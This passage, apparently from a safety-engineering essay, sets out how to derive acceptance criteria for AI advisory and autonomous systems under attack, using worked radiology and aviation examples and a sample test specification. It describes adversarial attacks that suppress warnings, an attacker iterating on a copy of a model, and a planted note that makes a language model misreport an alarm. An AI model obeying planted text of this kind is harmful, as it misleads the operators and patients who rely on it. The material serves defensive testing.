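The vertical bar means "given that", so $P(F\mid S)$ is the share of successful attacks in which the person follows the advice. When the person does follow it, $P(N\mid S,F)$ is the share of those cases in which nobody recovers the situation.

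The table works this out with invented figures.

| | Attack succeeds | Wrong output takes effect | No later recovery | Harm per attacked case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser with fairly sceptical users | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Adviser with trusting users | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.095 |
| Same model acting directly | 0.20 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The sceptical users prevent 40 percent of the harm the model would do on its own. The trusting users prevent only 5 percent, so an advisory system does almost as much harm with them as a fully autonomous one would.

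A fully autonomous system can also do less harm than an adviser. If its maker adds a monitor and a fallback that correct 80 percent of wrong actions, harm falls to $0.20\times0.20=0.04$, below the 0.06 for the adviser with sceptical users.

Suppose the approver tolerates harm in at most 5% of attacked cases. The adviser with sceptical users fails, but its maker could meet the limit by cutting the attack success rate to just under 17%, getting users to follow at most half of the wrong advice, or improving recovery so that less than 42% of the mistakes go uncorrected.

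These figures don't include how often attacks happen, because nobody can estimate that reliably. A criterion for attacks should therefore limit the harm per attacked case, not per year.

### Why separate averages can mislead

Multiplying the attack success rate from a laboratory test by the reliance rate from a trial with people works only if attacks succeed equally often on the cases that people judge well and the cases they judge badly.

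Suppose half of a hospital's scans are clear and half are ambiguous.

| | Clear scans | Ambiguous scans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Radiologist follows wrong advice | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Both happen | 0.015 | 0.315 | 0.165 |

Multiplying the two averages gives 0.12, but the true figure is 0.165. If half of these cases go unrecovered, harm is about 0.083, not the 0.06 implied by the product of the averages. An attacker who chooses only ambiguous scans raises the harm to about 0.16.

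The formula is still correct, but 0.60 is the wrong value for $P(F\mid S)$ because most successful attacks are on ambiguous scans. Radiologists follow the advice in $0.165/0.20$, or about 83 percent, of successful attacks. This pattern is plausible because a small change can more easily push a model across its warning threshold when it is already close, and people trust wrong answers more on difficult questions. Recovery may also be less likely, because a second radiologist will probably find the same scan ambiguous.

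Testers can evaluate an advisory system by following each case from start to finish. They attack the model, show the resulting advice to a person, and count how often the final decision is harmful. If 18 of 300 attacked cases end in a harmful decision, the best estimate of the rate is 0.06, but at 95 percent confidence the true rate could be nearly 0.09. An approver should compare the higher figure with the limit, because otherwise makers could benefit from running small tests that pass by luck.

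### Suppressed warnings

When an attack suppresses a warning, testers should compare how well people find the danger during the attack with how well they find it without the advisory system. The rate at which people follow wrong advice doesn't measure this harm, because a suppressed warning leaves them no advice to follow.

Suppose radiologists find 85 of 100 tumours unaided and 92 with a working scan tool. When an attack stops the tool from marking the tumours, they find only 75, because they take an unmarked scan as reassurance. They therefore miss ten more tumours than they would have without the tool.

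The tool may still be worth having on average. If $a$ is the share of tumour scans on which an attacker suppresses the mark, radiologists find as many tumours with the tool as without it when

$$0.92(1-a)+0.75a=0.85$$

which gives $a\approx0.41$. So the hospital as a whole benefits unless attackers succeed on more than 41 percent of tumour scans. But for a patient whom someone has targeted, the risk of a missed tumour rises from 8 to 25 percent. The approver should therefore set a limit for suppressed cases alone, such as "no more than 5 points worse than unaided". An average over all scans would hide the harm to the targeted patient.

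If the hospital lets the tool clear scans without a radiologist, there is no unaided reading to catch a tumour the tool misses. The tumour then goes unseen until the patient develops symptoms or has the next examination.

### What a test without failures proves

Suppose testers draw 300 attacks at random from a very large collection, run each one once, and none succeeds. By the same calculation as for the segregation test, the upper limit on the success rate $q$, with 95 percent confidence, is

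$$q=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx0.01$$

or about 1 percent. A common shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of trials.

This bound applies only to attacks drawn at random from the same collection, and only if the trials are independent. Three hundred altered versions of one patient's scan give much less information than one altered scan from each of 300 patients. An attacker searches for whatever works, so a model can pass all 300 trials and still fail against an attack that someone later designs for it.

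Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $q$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-q)^k$. When $q$ is 1 percent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance below 5 percent, $q$ has to be below about 1 in 2,000, and testers would need about 5,800 trials without a success to show that it is.

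Real attempts are rarely independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts. An attacker with a copy of the model can make all the failed attempts on that copy and submit only the change that works. A hospital that blocks an account after ten suspicious files would stop someone who has to guess, but not someone who has a copy.

People can help here. Suppose each failed attempt produces advice odd enough that there is a 5 percent chance a user reports it and the hospital ends the attack. The chance that the attacker succeeds first is then

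$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.99\times0.05}\approx0.17$$

no matter how many attempts they had planned. An approver could reasonably give an advisory component credit for this, provided that the hospital actually investigates reports. A fully autonomous system needs monitoring software, or staff who review its decisions, to get the same benefit.

### Failure rates and attacker effort

Safety engineers usually begin with a tolerable failure rate and derive a pass mark from it. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) does this for a neural network that warns pilots when their aircraft is taxiing towards a "No Entry" sign. Pilots are supposed to see the sign themselves, so a faulty alert counts as a minor failure, which aviation guidance allows up to once in 1,000 flight hours. From this, Pai derives a limit of one missed sign in 5,000 taxi operations.

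The software examines 12 images and alerts the crew if the network finds the sign in at least six. Suppose the network misses the sign in 10 percent of images and the misses are independent. The alert fails if there are seven or more misses, which has a probability of

$$\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}\,0.1^{i}\,0.9^{12-i}\approx0.00005$$

or one in 20,000. The network could miss the sign in up to 12.4 percent of images and still meet the limit. To estimate its error rate precisely enough, Pai calculates that testers need about 26,400 independent samples.

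This is a rigorous way to set a pass mark for ordinary errors, but it doesn't work for attacks. Pai assumes that processing adds no adversarial changes to the images and that each miss is independent of the others. A sticker on the sign would probably make the network miss it in many images in a row. In the extreme case, the network misses the sign in all 12 images on one approach in ten and in none on the others. It still misses 10 percent of images, but the alert fails once in ten approaches, 500 times as often as the limit allows.

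The alternative is to base the criterion on attacker effort. ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, has engineers rate how feasible an attack is and how much damage it would do. One of its methods rates feasibility by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment an attacker would need. A criterion for the scan tool might be that two specialists with a copy of the model, given 20 working days, can't hide more than 40 percent of tumours from it.

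The effort needed to find a flaw is a better measure against an attacker who searches for one, but it has weaknesses. The specialists testing the model may miss a flaw because they aren't very good. An approver can check this by first testing whether they find a known flaw in another model. The effort needed can also fall sharply after approval, when somebody publishes an attack or AI agents get better at finding one. Approvers should therefore record the budget, tools and date, and set a new budget at each retest.

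A failure-rate target suits noise, wear and the model's ordinary mistakes, and an effort criterion suits attacks. A component needs to meet both.

### Rules for systems that act alone

One might expect the rules for fully autonomous systems to contain the hard numbers that are missing for advisers. Mostly they don't.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. The maker must also track indicators that would show if the argument stopped being true once the product is in use. UL 4600 doesn't set a pass mark for safety. It requires a security plan but leaves most of the plan's content to other standards.

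ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, covers errors and inadequate performance of AI in the safety-related systems of road vehicles, whether the AI assists a driver or replaces one. For deliberate attacks, carmakers use ISO/SAE 21434, which also covers both kinds of system. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) sets the cybersecurity rules for approving vehicles, including those a person drives, and requires manufacturers to have a system for managing cybersecurity.

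The UN's first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles date from 24 June 2026 and take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists them as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft technical regulation, describes a safety case, audits of the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring after sale, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads. It notes that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements.

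The draft did include a comparison with people, requiring a vehicle to perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, objected that the text doesn't define that driver or explain how to demonstrate equivalence. It also called the rule that the vehicle "shall not cause collisions" unachievable as written, since sensors can be blocked and other road users are unpredictable. The objection has some merit, but an attack makes the comparison easier in one respect, because testers can show a human driver the same altered sign and see whether the person stops.

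At least one autonomous medical device has a precise pass mark. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. In April 2018 the FDA authorised it as the first device to give a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image. Patients who test positive go to an eye specialist, and those who test negative come back in a year.

Before the main trial of an autonomous diagnostic device, researchers set minimums of 85 percent for sensitivity, the share of diseased patients the device detects, and 82.5 percent for specificity, the share of patients without the disease it correctly clears. In the trial, which enrolled 900 patients, the device reached 87.2 percent sensitivity and 90.7 percent specificity. These minimums apply to the device's own output. Makers of tools that only mark suspicious regions, by contrast, usually test how well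 doctors read images with and without the tool.

The trial tested the device on ordinary patients and did not include attacks. If an attacker could hide a fifth of the cases that the device would otherwise detect, its sensitivity would fall to about 70 percent. Nobody would look at those images again before the next appointment, so nearly every successful attack of this kind would result in missed disease.

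*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) explains why the two kinds of system need different criteria. In its example, a learned controller steers a delivery vehicle on its own, so the vehicle's safety requirements are also the controller's. The overlap is smaller if a component controls only part of the system. For an advisory system, the approver has to work out how the requirements divide between the model and the person it advises.

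### Credit for the person

Engineers at chemical plants have long experience with this division. When they count an operator's response to an alarm as a layer of protection, they give it a risk reduction factor. A factor of 10 means the layer fails at most once in every ten times it is needed.

HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats an alarm as a low-integrity safety function if the plant claims a risk reduction factor of up to 10 for the alarm and the operator's response. If the plant claims more, the whole arrangement counts as a safety instrumented system, for which the relevant good practice is IEC 61511, the functional-safety standard for process plants. Under EEMUA's *Safety Related Alarm*, a definition from an association of industrial equipment users, the design must then meet at least safety integrity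 level 1, the lowest of four. The calculation must include the operator's action as well as the electronics.

Independence is another condition. Rockwell Automation's *Harnessing synergy between alarm management and process safety in process automation* explains that the alarm must not depend on other protective layers or be disabled by the event that starts the hazard.

*Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) found that the risk reduction companies credit to an operator's response to an alarm ranged from none to a factor of 100. ISA (2016), the automation engineers' society, suggested that 100 might be the most a plant should claim for its control system and alarm together, because of the human element. Logerot (2022), in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, asked whether plants do enough to ensure that the response works 90 percent of the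 time. HSE's guidance doesn't settle how reliable an operator is.

It would be wrong to transfer this alarm credit to an adviser under attack, because the credit is for doing what the alarm calls for, while a person protects against manipulated advice by refusing it. An operator who obeys nine alarms out of ten may obey false reassurances just as often.

The credit for users refusing wrong advice is a factor of $1/w$, where $w$ is the rate at which users rely on wrong advice. The factor is 1.7 when $w$ is 0.60 and about 1.05 when $w$ is 0.95. For a factor of 10, users would have to reject 90 percent of the wrong advice. The dermatology physicians, whose adviser was not under attack, gave up a right answer in 35 percent of cases, which would give a factor of about 3.

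An adviser can even destroy credit that a plant has already claimed. Suppose operators respond correctly to a pressure alarm nine times in ten. Then the plant installs a language model, and someone plants a note that makes it call the alarm a sensor fault. If operators believe the model 60 percent of the time and otherwise respond as before, the response fails with probability

$$0.60+0.40\times0.10=0.64$$

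The risk reduction factor drops from 10 to about 1.6, even though the alarm works perfectly. The plant's safety calculation would be wrong even if it had included no credit for the adviser.

The independence condition is a sensible rule for advisory systems. Human review should count as a safeguard only if the reviewer has evidence the attacker can't alter and time to examine it, and a trial has shown that reviewers use it. Otherwise the factor for human review should be 1, as if the system acted alone.

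### Other differences

A pilot's reaction time can make an adviser's task harder. In Pai's example, the aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second, can brake at 6 metres per second squared, and has to detect the sign from 85 metres away. Braking takes about 20 metres, and the aircraft covers another 46 metres in the 3 seconds a pilot needs to react. That leaves the network 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to detect the sign. If the software applied the brakes immediately on detection, the network would have 4.2 seconds. An attack that delays detection by 2 seconds could therefore defeat the adviser but not the automatic brake. The acceptance criterion for an adviser should count a warning that comes too late for the pilot to stop as a missed one.

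The two kinds of system also need different fallbacks. A fully autonomous system has to reach a safe state by itself, for example by stopping the vehicle. An advisory system may stop giving advice, as long as users notice and can finish the task. This fallback is easier to build, but it fails if users have lost the skill to work unaided or no longer have enough staff to do so.

Human trials matter most for advisory systems, because the acceptance criterion depends on how often users rely on the advice. They also matter for autonomous systems. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety regulator, lists safe interaction between the vehicle and its user among the draft's contents. A passenger who wrongly believes the vehicle is driving itself is a danger even if the software works.

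Advisory and fully autonomous systems both need retesting because, as Owotogbe and colleagues point out, robustness evidence goes out of date when the data, the model or the conditions of use change. For an advisory system, those conditions include the people who use it. If a hospital halves the time allowed per scan, $w$ may rise even though the model stays the same, so the old trial no longer supports the approval. The ISO/IEC draft would require a re-evaluation to repeat the original verification and validation, but it is about the network and would not detect a change in staffing.

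Monitoring after approval is harder for advisory systems too. If an autonomous vehicle brakes for no reason, its records show what the software did, but the final report on a tumour that a radiologist missed shows only the radiologist's decision, unless the hospital also stores the tool's advice and the exact image it received. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes proposed guidance under which makers of automated vehicles would report any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant control unit. A similar duty for advisory systems would help only if someone kept the advice and the inputs.

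| Requirement | Advisory component | Fully autonomous system |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outcomes | Harmful decisions by the person, and dangers missed compared with working unaided | Harmful actions by the system, compared with a careful person doing the task |
| Reaction time | The warning must leave enough time for a person to understand and act | The system must act in time |
| Credit for a person | Only as much as a trial under attack supports | None for approving outputs, since nobody does |
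| Fallback | A clear notice that there is no advice, and a person who can finish the task | The system reaches a safe state by itself |
| False alarms | A limit on false warnings and on the loss of trust that follows | A limit on needless actions |
| Human trials | Reliance on right and wrong advice, and unaided performance | How users start, stop and understand the system |
| Retesting | After changes to the model, display, workload or staff | After changes to the model, sensors or operating conditions |

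### Should the standard for advisers be lower?

Advisory systems arguably need a lower standard because people stop some of the harm. Pai's alert has a lenient failure limit because the pilot is the main safeguard. If the same network applied the brakes and regulators classed its failure as major, the limit would be 100 times stricter. Too strict a robustness standard also has a drawback, because robust image models tend to be less accurate on unaltered images.

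This argument is weak unless someone has measured the person's contribution instead of assuming it. Pilots in the simulator followed nearly all the early false collision advisories, and an attacker can choose cases where people are least likely to object.

Others would apply the same standard to advisory and autonomous systems. *AI-DAL* (Cox, 2024) proposes security levels for AI based on how bad the consequences of failure would be, as in aviation. An advisory system and an autonomous system would be on the same level if the failure of either could kill someone. This is simple to enforce, and makers couldn't get a lower level by adding a "confirm" button. The level would also still apply if a customer later connected the advice to an automatic control. But if the model had to meet the same limit regardless of how well operators could catch its errors, the standard would give makers no reason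 to improve the display or provide an independent gauge.

Advisory systems should meet a stricter standard than fully autonomous ones on a few measures. They have less time, as the taxiing example shows. They have to limit false alarms, because each one can make people ignore the next real warning. They also have to report their reasons and confidence levels accurately, since a user may rely on these to decide, whereas an automatic brake doesn't depend on a user's decision.

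It seems most defensible to set the same limit on harm for advisory and fully autonomous systems, and to allow an advisory system a weaker model only to the extent that a trial shows people compensate for the weakness. The stricter limits on timing, false alarms and explanations would also apply.

### A sample specification for the scan tool

The specification below is for a tool that marks suspicious regions while a radiologist reads the scan. The figures are illustrative, and a hospital would need to set its own before testing starts.

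1. **Component.** The test covers one version of the model, with the warning threshold, image processing and screen layout that the hospital will use.
2. **Attackers.** One attacker has a copy of the model and can edit files in the image archive. Another can send in files from an outside clinic and sees only the tool's marks.
3. **Permitted changes.** The first set of attacks makes changes that radiologists don't notice in a blind check. The second set removes or inserts a convincing tumour.
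4. **Effort.** Two specialists who know the defences have 20 working days and a fixed computing budget. They also run a standard set of attacks, and the report gives the worst result for each scan.
5. **Scans.** The test uses 300 scans with tumours that the tool marks correctly before the attack, and 300 healthy scans that it leaves unmarked. The maker hasn't seen any of them.
6. **People.** Twenty-one radiologists each read 30 tumour scans unaided and 30 on which an attack has suppressed the mark, spread among several hundred ordinary scans. No radiologist sees the same scan twice.

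The number of readings follows from the pass mark. Suppose radiologists miss 15 percent of tumours unaided, and the hospital wants to show that they miss at most 5 points more when an attack suppresses the mark. For 95 percent confidence and an 80 percent chance of passing if there is truly no difference, each condition needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\times2\times0.15\times0.85}{0.05^2}\approx631$$

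readings, and 21 radiologists with 30 scans each provide 630. Repeated readings by the same person make the true number somewhat higher.

The table gives the pass thresholds for the advisory system and, for comparison, for a version that clears unmarked scans without a radiologist. Each threshold applies to the unfavourable end of the 95 percent confidence interval.

| Measure under attack | Tool advises | Tool clears scans alone |
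|---|---|---|
| Tumours missed in the final result | At most 5 points more than radiologists miss unaided | Same limit, applied to the tool's own misses |
| Tumours hidden from the tool | At most 40% of those it marks before the attack | No separate limit, because every hidden tumour is a missed one |
| Healthy scans falsely marked | At most 15% | At most 15%, and a radiologist reads every marked scan |
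| False marks that radiologists accept as tumours | At most 10% | At most 10% |
| Genuine marks followed after a week of false ones | At most 5 points fewer than before | At most 5 points fewer than before |
| Tool unavailable or scan fails an integrity check | Screen shows "no advice", and at least 95% of radiologists notice | Scan goes to a radiologist every time |

With 300 tumour scans, the advisory tool meets the 40 percent limit if the attackers hide no more than 105, because the upper end of the range is then just under 40 percent. The limit is loose because the criterion in the first row already controls the harm. The limit is included in case radiologists come to rely on the tool more than they did in the trial.

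To pass, the version that clears scans alone could miss at most about 20 percent of tumours under attack, including those it would miss without an attack. No current image model is likely to meet that limit, judging by the leading models on RobustBench, which get a quarter or more of their images wrong under attack. The advisory version could pass with the same model if radiologists read the scans it leaves unmarked as carefully as they would without its advice.

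If the tool fails only the criterion for tumours missed in the final result, the hospital could still use it as a second check after the radiologist has written a report. If it fails on false marks or lost trust, the maker has to change the threshold or the model and repeat the test. If it fails the integrity check, the hospital shouldn't connect it to the archive.

The hospital repeats the attacks after every change to the model or its defences, and at least once a year with new specialists. It repeats the trial with radiologists when the screen, the reading time or the staffing changes. If the hospital later decides that nobody needs to read unmarked scans, the advisory approval lapses that day, and the tool has to meet the criteria for clearing scans on its own.
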